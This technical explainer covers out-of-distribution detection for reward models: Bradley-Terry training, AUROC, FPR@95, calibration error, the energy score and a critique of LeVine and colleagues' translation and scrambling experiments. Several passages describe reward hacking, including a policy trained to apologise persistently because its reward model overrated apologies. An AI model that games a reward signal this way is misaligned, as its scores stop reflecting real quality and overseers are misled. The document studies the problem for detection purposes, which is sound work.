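# Detecting out-of-distribution prompts and responses in reward models

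## Reward models, shifted inputs and how detection is measured

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. It learns what counts as better from comparisons people have made. Language model developers use this number in place of a person's opinion because one training run can produce tens of thousands of responses, and hiring people to read them all would be slow and expensive.

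The comparisons used to train a reward model cover only a small part of what users ask and what language models write. The reward usually approximates human judgment fairly well on inputs that resemble this training data, but it tends to be less accurate on other inputs. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and those that differ markedly from it are called out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection means trying to identify individual OOD inputs so that a developer can discount the reward or get a second opinion. Researchers have proposed several detectors, many of which were first developed for image classification.

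Unfamiliar inputs and reward model errors often occur together, but a reward model can rank strange responses correctly and make mistakes on ordinary ones. An experiment that measures only how familiar an input is therefore does not show whether the reward model is wrong about it.

### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models are trained on human choices. The announcement of Ai2's *RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark for reward models, describes the usual procedure. Labelers see a prompt with several candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then turns their picks into triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. Each triple is called a preference pair.

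A reward model normally starts out as a language model. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a typical recipe. The developer takes a language model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers (the SFT model) and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that outputs one number. Training on the preference pairs then adjusts both the new layer and the rest of the network.

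To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, on which the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

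Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 3.1 and the rejected one 1.7. The logistic function turns the difference of 1.4 into a probability of about 80%, and the loss on that pair is 0.22. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 20% and the loss 1.62, so training would raise the preferred response's reward relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. The loss depends only on differences, so it doesn't determine the overall level of the rewards.

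A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs held back from training in which it gives the chosen response the higher reward. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

One variant, the pairwise preference model, takes both responses together and outputs how strongly one is preferred. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, write this quantity as *p(x, y₁, y₂)*, and it replaces the reward difference in the loss above. Because the model needs both responses, it cannot score one alone.

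### What the number is for

The best-known use is reinforcement learning. Here the language model in training, the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers rarely maximize the reward outright. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

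The term *D*_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two probability distributions lie apart, and β sets how much that distance costs.

Best-of-N selection gets some of the same benefit without further training. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the user sees the one with the highest reward.

A reward model can also serve as a monitor. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, point out that developers use reward models after deployment to estimate how well a response follows a desired behavior, such as being helpful or harmless. A monitor often scores a single response with nothing to compare it with, which is slightly awkward because the reward model was trained only on comparisons.

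Scalar reward models, which output a single number, have had alternatives for some time. Alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists verifiable rewards, which a program can check and which are used mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria for another language model to judge. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply broadly but are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

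Language models used as judges can be far more accurate than scalar models. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and content favor different responses, Xu and colleagues report 46.6% for a leading scalar model of the time, which is below chance, and 78.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which can take many times longer than a single pass through a scalar model. Developers have made different choices between the two. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing scalar reward models entirely with a language model that grades responses using rubrics. *Rufus-Air* (2026), by Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, starts training with rewards that are hard to game and leaves the preference reward until the very end, so that the policy has less time to exploit it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes a replacement for scalar reward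 models but still calls them the standard interface for training on human feedback. Scalar models have therefore been replaced mostly where answers can be checked, and elsewhere they remain the option that takes less compute.

### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

An input to a reward model has two parts, and either can depart from the training data. Imagine a reward model whose preference pairs consist of cooking questions with short, plain answers. A question about tax law with a short, plain answer is a shifted prompt. A cooking question answered in rhyming couplets is a shifted response. Tax law in couplets is both. (Some inputs don't fit the scheme neatly. A fluent answer to some other cooking question contains nothing unusual in either part; only the combination is odd.)

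Distribution shift also varies in degree. Near-OOD inputs, such as a question about wine, differ slightly from the training data, while far-OOD inputs, such as a string of random words, differ greatly. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and each experimenter chooses one to suit their data.

Prompts shift when users change what they ask, and responses shift with them. Responses also shift because optimizing the policy against the reward model changes what the policy writes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, explains that the reward model learns under one distribution of prompts and responses, and optimization then moves the policy to another. Accurate predictions under the first distribution don't guarantee accurate predictions under the second. The policy may write responses that were rare in the preference data or missing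 from it.

The size of the effect follows from the objective above. Its exact solution multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this an exponential tilting of the reference policy. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses share some quirk, and the reward model scores them 3 points above all the others, which score alike. With β = 1, their weight grows by a factor of about 20, and their share of the policy's output rises from 1% to 17%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 403 and the share is 80%. Best-of-N has a similar effect without any training. Among 100 samples, at least one has the quirk 63% of the time, and best-of-N then always selects a response that has it.

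A kind of response that labelers rarely saw can become most of what the reward model has to score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) add in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A reward model therefore always generalizes from a tiny sample, and as the policy moves away from that sample, the model has to extrapolate beyond its data instead of interpolating between known cases.

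If the quirk in the example makes responses better, there is no problem. If the reward model merely overrates it, the result is reward hacking, also called reward overoptimization, in which the reward model's score goes up but the response gets no better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Reinforcement learning drove the policy to apologize persistently, and the training run collapsed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote the standard study of reward overoptimization. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger one, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N.

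Judges that write out their reasoning can also become unreliable when a policy trains against them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such judges to train policies to write stories, and measured quality with a separate, larger judge model. One policy's rating from the larger judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. They also compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the other judges reached higher ratings. The comparison is not clean, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method and the larger judge matches readers' votes on only 79% of pairs. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set seems to be a poor guide to how reliable a judge remains once a policy trains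 against it.

However, distribution shift can occur without reward hacking. A policy that really improves will also write responses unlike its old ones, and a detector that flags unfamiliar responses will flag those too.

### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade them

OOD detection in classification has a simple form, and researchers took it over for reward models. A detector computes a number for each input, the OOD score. LeVine and colleagues state the goal as keeping the scores of familiar inputs far from those of unfamiliar ones. The developer then picks a threshold and flags everything above it. (Some detectors run the other way, with low values for suspicious inputs; flipping the sign takes care of that.)

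Ten made-up preference pairs show how researchers evaluate a detector. A higher score means a more suspicious pair, and the bottom row shows whether the reward model gave the preferred response the higher reward.

| OOD score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | ID | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |
| Reward model's ranking | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |

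The most common measure is the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. Five OOD and five ID inputs make 25 pairs. The OOD input with score 4 scores higher than three of the ID inputs, those with 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and those with 9 and 10 score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means that ID inputs tend to get more suspicious scores than OOD inputs.

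AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a developer has to choose one, and too many false alarms make a detector useless. FPR@95 sets the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass unflagged, then reports the percentage of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" by convention means "accepted as familiar". With only five ID inputs, all five must pass to reach 95%, so the threshold must be just above 8. The OOD inputs with scores 4, 6 and 7 also pass, so FPR@95 is 60%.

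A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore miss most OOD inputs. In the toy list, this happens because of one unusual ID input with a score of 8. If its score were 5.5, AUROC would rise only from 84% to 92%, while FPR@95 would drop from 60% to 20%. FPR@95 depends heavily on the few most unusual ID inputs, so it helps to look at both figures.

Neither grade uses the bottom row of the table. The reward model in the example is right on 80% of the ID pairs and 60% of the OOD pairs, so shift does reduce its accuracy. But when each pair it got wrong is compared with each pair it got right, the wrong pair has the higher OOD score in 11 of 21 comparisons, or 52%. The score separates unfamiliar from familiar inputs fairly well, but it is close to chance at finding errors.

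### Calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model has a built-in measure of confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that the response it ranks higher is preferred. In the example with rewards of 3.1 and 1.7, that probability was 80%. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To compute it, a researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

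$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{|D|}\,\big|\mathrm{confidence}(B_m) - \mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |*B_m*| is the number of predictions in bin *m* and |*D*| is the total number. For example, suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 48 right (80%), a gap of 10 points. It is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 22 right (55%), a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. A reward model that ranks at random and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE does not mean that a reward model is good.

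When the true answers are known, researchers can track a reward's calibration as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for 25,600 responses per training run, using an answer key that the reward had no access to. Its proposed method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 on the policy's own responses, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model, and the method's average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. A changing policy therefore does not always make the reward unreliable, at least on questions that have an answer key.

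A reward model's confidence can be near 50% for two reasons. The two responses may be about equally good, so that people disagree about which is better. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels, and collecting more of the same labels will not remove it. The training data may also have contained nothing like this pair. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data and shrinks as the data grows. OOD scores are meant to measure the epistemic kind. When only some pairs can be sent to a stronger judge for a second opinion, the distinction helps decide which ones to send. Xu and colleagues expect the judge to help on pairs that the training data failed to cover, and to add little on pairs where human preferences are split.

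## How the energy score is carried over from image classifiers

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each picture, it computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is used as the classifier's confidence in its answer.

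In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed treating a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a warning sign that an image comes from another distribution or that the classifier has got it wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, MSP separated the classifier's errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 93%, and photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 95%.

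MSP was also tested on a text classifier that judged whether film reviews were favorable. With only two classes, this classifier is closer to a reward model choosing between two responses. MSP detected the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 82% and distinguished product reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 95%. Small shifts were much harder to detect. For a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, MSP detected words from blogs with an AUROC of 61%.

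MSP can be badly misleading if read directly as a confidence level. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. MSP still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got higher values.

### The energy score

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as 5, −5 and −5. If familiar pictures tend to have larger logits overall, MSP throws away useful information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. For a picture *x* and a classifier with *K* classes, where *f_c(x)* is the logit for class *c*, the energy is:

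$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)}$$

A higher energy means a less familiar image. The name comes from physics, where free energy has the same form. The general formula also has a temperature that rescales the logits, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made detection worse, so it is set to 1 and drops out of the formula.

They give an example with two pictures, one from CIFAR-10 and one from a set of photographed house numbers. A CIFAR-10 classifier was almost equally confident about both, with an MSP of 1.0 for the familiar picture and 0.99 for the house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to separate with a threshold. The two scores are related by a simple identity:

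$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x)$$

Familiar pictures tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference used to separate them from unfamiliar pictures.

Liu and colleagues argue that training gives familiar pictures low energy. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Once the classifier gets most training pictures right, the correct logit is usually the largest and dominates the sum used to compute the energy, so raising it lowers the energy.

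This happens even with two classes. Suppose the logits are 2 and 0, and the class with logit 2 is correct. A small training step might change them to 2.1 and −0.1, which lowers the energy from −2.13 to −2.21. If the class with logit 0 is correct, a step of the same size changes them to 1.9 and 0.1, which raises the energy to −2.05. Training thus lowers the energy of pictures the classifier already gets right and can raise the energy of those it gets wrong.

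The argument does not establish the energy of pictures outside the training set, which a detector depends on. Liu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that low-energy pictures are the most likely to occur in the training distribution. The loss does not guarantee this. Adding the same number to all the logits of a picture lowers its energy by that number but leaves its probabilities and loss unchanged, so a network could shift the energy of each picture by a different amount without affecting the loss.

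In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) describe many OOD scores for classifiers as heuristics that lack a rigorous interpretation as a likelihood. (Li also worked on the energy score.) The paper's own score has such an interpretation, but only because the network's features are constrained to a sphere and trained to follow a chosen distribution. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained this way, so the case for using energy with them rests mostly on how well it detects OOD inputs.

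### Image results in 2020 and later

Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier and six sets of unfamiliar pictures. Energy cut the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%, but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On two sets, textures and house numbers, energy had a lower AUROC than MSP. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FPR@95 fell from 80% to 74% and AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. Further training that raised the energy of extra unlabeled pictures cut FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 to 3%.

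When LeVine and colleagues chose energy for reward models in 2023, they wrote that nearly all OOD benchmarks favored it over MSP. They cited three papers from 2021, each of which introduced a detector of its own. A broader comparison from 2023 gives a more mixed picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran about 40 methods under common rules on four sets of training images. These are their AUROCs for the two scores, in percent:

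| Training images | Near-OOD: MSP | Near-OOD: energy | Far-OOD: MSP | Far-OOD: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

Energy always scores higher than MSP on far-OOD images, by half a point to four points. On near-OOD images, MSP is ahead in three cases out of four, and the gap is always less than a point. Burapacheep and Li found similar results with an ImageNet classifier, where energy led by almost five points on far-OOD images and trailed very slightly on near-OOD ones. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, still describes energy as an improvement over MSP that needs no retraining. That seems fair for large shifts, but a policy that has only begun to drift from its starting point probably produces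 near-OOD responses, and the image results give little reason to prefer energy for those.

The comparison also depends on what the detector is for. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports that no modern detector beats MSP on benchmarks for finding a classifier's own errors. The paper attributes the apparent progress on older benchmarks mostly to fewer false alarms, with little improvement in detecting new classes. MSP flags many familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong, which count as false alarms in a test of unfamiliarity, and newer detectors flag fewer of them.

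One test by Zhang and colleagues uses a network that is closer to a reward model because it outputs a single number, a person's age estimated from a photograph of the face. The resemblance is only partial, since the network computes this number from 101 logits, one for each age from 0 to 100. On pictures of textures, MSP had an AUROC of 58% and energy had 45%, which is worse than guessing. On pictures of places, energy had 64% and MSP had 40%, again worse than guessing.

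### From classes to responses

A reward model has one output and no classes, so a single input gives the energy formula nothing to add up. LeVine and colleagues get around this by treating the two responses in a preference pair as two classes and their rewards as the logits. For a prompt with responses that receive rewards *r₀* and *r₁*, the score is:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

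As in the original, a higher value means a less familiar input. MSP carries over in the same way, as the larger of the two softmax probabilities. (The word "energy" has another use in this field: *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses it for a learned function that corrects a reward model's scores.)

The formula fits reward models better than one might expect, because the softmax of two rewards is the Bradley-Terry probability:

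$$\frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_0-r_1)}} = \sigma(r_0-r_1)$$

Training a reward model on preference pairs is mathematically the same as training a two-class classifier whose logits are the two responses' rewards. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a pair is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response the reward model ranks higher.

The meaning of the score is harder to transfer. In LeVine and colleagues' explanation of energy in a classifier, the logit for a class grows as the input looks more like that class's training examples, so the sum over classes measures resemblance to the training set as a whole. But the two responses in a preference pair are not classes with their own training examples. Their order is arbitrary, and the same function scores both. Each reward estimates how good a response is, not how much it resembles the training data.

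### What the transferred score measures

A little algebra shows what *S* responds to. Let *a* be the higher of the two rewards and *d* the gap between them, so that the lower reward is *a* − *d*. Then:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{a} + e^{a-d}\right) = -a - \log\left(1+e^{-d}\right)$$

The gap is never negative, so *e* to the power −*d* lies between 0 and 1, and the last logarithm lies between 0 and log 2, which is about 0.69. *S* is therefore minus the higher reward, to within 0.69. MSP depends only on the gap:

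$$\mathrm{MSP} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Four made-up pairs show how differently the two scores behave.

| Rewards | Gap | MSP | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.88 | −3.13 |
| −1 and −3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −3.69 |
| 3 and −3 | 6 | 0.998 | −3.00 |

The pairs (3, 1) and (−1, −3) have the same gap, so MSP is the same for both. *S* differs by 4 between them, exactly as much as each reward does. Among the three pairs whose better response scores 3, MSP covers almost its whole range, while *S* changes by only 0.69.

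When two responses both have a reward of 3, *S* is slightly lower than when one of them is far worse, so the tie looks more familiar. But the tie's MSP is 0.50, the value that most strongly suggests an out-of-distribution input. For a fixed higher reward, the two scores always rank pairs by familiarity in opposite orders.

In a classifier with many classes, energy can differ more from the largest logit, by up to log *K*, which is 6.9 for a thousand classes, but even there the difference hardly matters in practice. When Zhang and colleagues also tested the largest logit alone as a score on ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was 76.5% on near-OOD pictures and 89.6% on far-OOD pictures, compared with 75.9% and 89.5% for energy. With two responses, the difference is at most 0.69, so a developer who flags pairs with a high *S* is more or less flagging pairs in which even the better response has a low reward.

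*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises watching for responses with an unusually high reward and little independent support, but such responses have a low *S* and so count as familiar.

### One response or many

Nothing in the formula requires exactly two responses. For *N* responses to the same prompt it becomes:

$$S_N = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}, \qquad -a-\log N \;\le\; S_N \;\le\; -a$$

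Here *a* is the highest of the *N* rewards, which in best-of-N selection is the reward of the response the user sees. *S* stays close to −*a* when the other rewards are much lower. For example, adding responses with rewards of −1 and −3 to a pair with rewards of 3 and 1 only moves *S* from −3.13 to −3.15.

Several good candidates have a larger effect on *S*. Sixteen responses that all score 3 give an *S* of −5.77, while one such response gives −3, even though the prompt is equally familiar in both cases. A developer should therefore compare *S* only between prompts with the same number of responses, *N*, or replace the sum with an average, which removes the effect of *N* when all the rewards are equal.

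With one response, the logarithm undoes the exponential and *S* equals −*r*, so for a monitor that scores single responses after deployment, the energy score contains no information beyond the reward. MSP is also uninformative in this case, since the softmax probability of a single response is always 1.

A pairwise preference model, by contrast, gives an MSP directly but not an energy, because the energy depends on the overall level of the rewards and the model doesn't output separate rewards.

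### What each score needs access to

LeVine and colleagues started with energy because it needs only the reward model's outputs, which may be all that someone using the model through another company's service can see. They passed over several groups of detectors that need more, calling them inconvenient or impossible to use in that situation. They also avoided measuring distance to the training set, because developers do not always release or even identify their training data.

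| What the score needs | Examples from image classification | Can outsiders use it if the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | MSP, energy, largest logit | Yes, and also without the weights |
| Gradients when scoring an input | ODIN, GradNorm | Yes |
| Hidden activations | ReAct, ASH | Yes |
| Hidden activations and a store of familiar examples | Nearest neighbors, Mahalanobis distance | Yes, if they have the training data or a good substitute |
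| A change to training | Generalized ODIN, energy fine-tuning | Only by training the model further |

Gradient methods measure how a small change in the input or the weights would affect the output. ODIN, for example, slightly alters the image before scoring it. Words can't be altered slightly, so on a reward model the change would have to be made to the vectors that represent them. Among activation-shaping methods, ReAct caps unusually large values in a late layer of the network, and ASH removes a large share of the values there. Nearest-neighbor methods measure how far an input's hidden features are from those of stored examples, while the Mahalanobis distance compares them with the mean and covariance of the stored features.

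The objection to using gradients and activations no longer applies when a model's weights are public, because anyone can run the model and read its internal values. The objection about training data still applies, but it is weaker than it looks because the energy score also needs in-distribution examples to set its threshold. Liu and colleagues choose their threshold so that most in-distribution inputs pass. The same examples may be enough for a distance score, although estimating a distribution in thousands of dimensions takes many more examples than setting one threshold.

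Neither objection really applied to the experiment by LeVine and colleagues. They used a DeBERTa reward model from the OpenAssistant project, whose weights are public, and they name its training set. Energy makes sense as a baseline that others could apply to closed models, though other methods were also possible for this model.

Speed and memory use are another argument for scores that use only outputs. Zhang and colleagues timed their detectors on an image classifier and found that MSP and the largest logit added almost no time, while some others, including nearest neighbors, could slow inference by orders of magnitude. Several distance scores also need memory to store features. The extra time probably matters less for a large reward model, which already takes a lot of compute to run.

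It is hard to tell from image results which of the more demanding scores would be worth the extra effort. With an older type of network, ASH reached 95.7% AUROC on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, six points above energy. Both ASH and ReAct did much worse on transformers, the type of network used for language models and reward models, whereas a variant of the Mahalanobis distance improved.

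## A test of the energy score on translated and scrambled text

LeVine and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released their test of the energy score in November 2023. They measured how much worse a reward model performs on unfamiliar prompts and responses, then checked whether the energy score could detect those inputs.

The reward model was deberta-v3-large-v2 from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It is an encoder, a network that processes a whole text at once and does not generate text. Another developer's model card, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, lists it at 435 million parameters, while reward models in more recent research often have 7 billion or more. OpenAssistant's own card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists four sets of preference data used in training. LeVine and colleagues tested the model on one of them, Summarize From Feedback, in which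 the prompt is a text (typically a Reddit post) and the two responses are summaries of it.

The model's accuracy on unaltered pairs was 72.3%, close to the 71.47% that OpenAssistant reports for its own held-out summaries. This accuracy is good given how noisy the labels are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which introduced the dataset, estimates that labelers agreed with the researchers on only about 73% of comparisons.

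### Accuracy and calibration on translated text

LeVine and colleagues needed inputs that differed from the training data but kept the original meaning, so that the human labels would still apply. They translated the English text into French, Spanish and German with OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models. For each language, they translated only the prompts, only the responses, or both, and averaged the results over the three languages.

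| Translated part | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.53% | 86.8% |
| Prompts | 70.29% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| Responses | 65.69% | 20.03% | 85.7% |
| Both | 64.44% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. It is an upper limit on average confidence, because the ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, the sum equals average confidence.

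Translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, almost a third of its margin over guessing. If the limits in the last column are close to the true values, confidence fell by only about one point. The model's ECE rose because accuracy fell much more than confidence.

Translating the prompts instead improved the ECE, which fell by 3.7 points. Accuracy fell by two points, and confidence probably fell by more. LeVine and colleagues call the improvement very slight and conclude that shifted prompts leave calibration largely unaffected. That seems to understate the change, since they treat a 5.5-point rise for translated responses as serious. The model started out overconfident, so lowering its confidence more than its accuracy brings the two closer together. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that the model handles French prompts well.

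The three languages gave very similar results. With translated responses, accuracy ranged from 65.17% in German to 66.39% in Spanish. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experiments, because all three tests used the same pairs, reward model and family of translation models.

An ECE of 14.53% on familiar text is high, though not unusual for a reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports values from 5.18% to 26.72% for three much larger models on RewardBench. A simple rescaling can remove some of this error. *WildReward* (2026) fits one to the reward differences on half of a test set and gets an ECE below 3% on the other half. But rescaling would probably not have solved the problem with translated responses. If the model is about as confident on French summaries as on English ones, a correction that works for the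 English summaries will leave it overconfident on the French ones.

### Scrambled text and the calibration pattern

Translation produces only one size of shift per language, so LeVine and colleagues also scrambled the English text to vary the size. Each word had some probability of an insertion, a deletion or a replacement with a random word, and a higher probability meant a larger shift. They ran every setting 10 times with different random changes.

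In their example, a Reddit user asks whether a relationship "can be fixed or not". At a probability of 25%, the relationship becomes a "juryman vasty relationship" and "fixed" becomes "trombidiid", but a reader can still follow the sentence. At 75%, it is mostly unintelligible, with words such as "waxflower" and "keratitis". LeVine and colleagues use scrambled text because they can control the amount of scrambling, and they don't claim that it resembles any shift a deployed model would encounter.

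Accuracy fell as the scrambling increased, and again shifted responses did more damage than shifted prompts. Calibration on scrambled responses followed a pattern that LeVine and colleagues describe as new:

- With light scrambling (near-OOD), accuracy fell faster than confidence. The model became overconfident, and its ECE was worse than on untouched text.
- With heavy scrambling (far-OOD), confidence dropped quickly and caught up with accuracy. The ECE ended up lower than on untouched text.

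The likely reason is the gap between the two rewards, which determines the model's confidence. A gap of 1.9 gives 87% confidence, and a gap of 0.2 gives 55%. When a few words are wrong, the reward model still gives a clearly higher reward to one summary, but more often to the wrong one. When both summaries are strings of unrelated words, little distinguishes them, so their rewards are close and confidence drops toward 50%. Accuracy also drops toward 50%, so the two end up about equal.

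The good far-OOD calibration therefore doesn't show that the reward model can rank summaries well. A model that has lost nearly all ability to rank them can still have a low ECE. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also points out this weakness of binned measures. The model's low confidence is still useful, because a developer who sees 52% confidence knows not to rely on the ranking.

The labels are another reason for caution, because people chose between the original summaries. Once most words have changed, there may be no right answer about which summary is better. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge this and include the heavy scrambling only to show the pattern at its extreme. Some of the accuracy loss measured under heavy scrambling could come from labels that no longer apply.

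Scrambling the prompts reduced the reward model's accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected, even when the prompt was completely random. The model can apparently rank two summaries fairly well without the text they summarize, perhaps by their fluency, length or level of detail. This robustness to strange prompts is somewhat unwelcome, because a summary also has to be faithful to its source.

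Translated text behaved roughly like text scrambled at a probability of 15%, which is near-OOD. LeVine and colleagues conjecture that the network was pretrained on many languages and learned to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, so that French is only mildly out of distribution. They didn't test this. The model card lists English as the only language, but this may refer to the preference data and not the pretraining data. Shared names, numbers and punctuation, or the relative length of the two summaries, could also help preserve some of the ranking across languages.

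### What the energy score detected

LeVine and colleagues then computed the energy score *S* for each pair and compared shifted pairs with untouched ones. These are the averages for the three languages:

| Translated part | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.84% | 71.46% |
| Prompts | 63.11% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.12% | 60.21% |

The score does better than guessing in every row but is a weak detector. A threshold that lets through 95% of the English pairs also lets through more than 71% of the pairs with translated responses.

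LeVine and colleagues conclude that shifted responses are easier to detect than shifted prompts. The AUROC is almost 10 points higher for responses, which supports this, but the FPR@95 is practically the same for both. If false alarms must be limited to 5% of familiar pairs, the detector would catch about 28.5% of the shifted pairs in either case. It detects shifted responses better almost entirely at looser thresholds, where it also raises more false alarms.

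The appendix gives an FPR@95 of 60.88% for French prompts, 72.17% for German and 73.45% for Spanish. These average 68.8%, not the stated 71.5%. The French figure looks like a misprint for 68.88%, which would give exactly 71.5% and the stated standard deviation of 1.92. If 60.88% were correct, the comparison would change, and shifted prompts would be the easier ones to detect at this threshold.

The energy score detected scrambled text better as the scrambling increased, as one would hope from an OOD score. But the reward model is most overconfident on near-OOD text, where the score detects little. On far-OOD text, where the score works better, the model's confidence has already dropped, and a developer could have used that drop as a warning without computing the energy score.

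The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't reliably detect near-OOD inputs either, because it is the reward model's confidence, which barely changes on them. LeVine and colleagues found that MSP performed worse than energy on scrambled text, and they report no MSP results for the translations.

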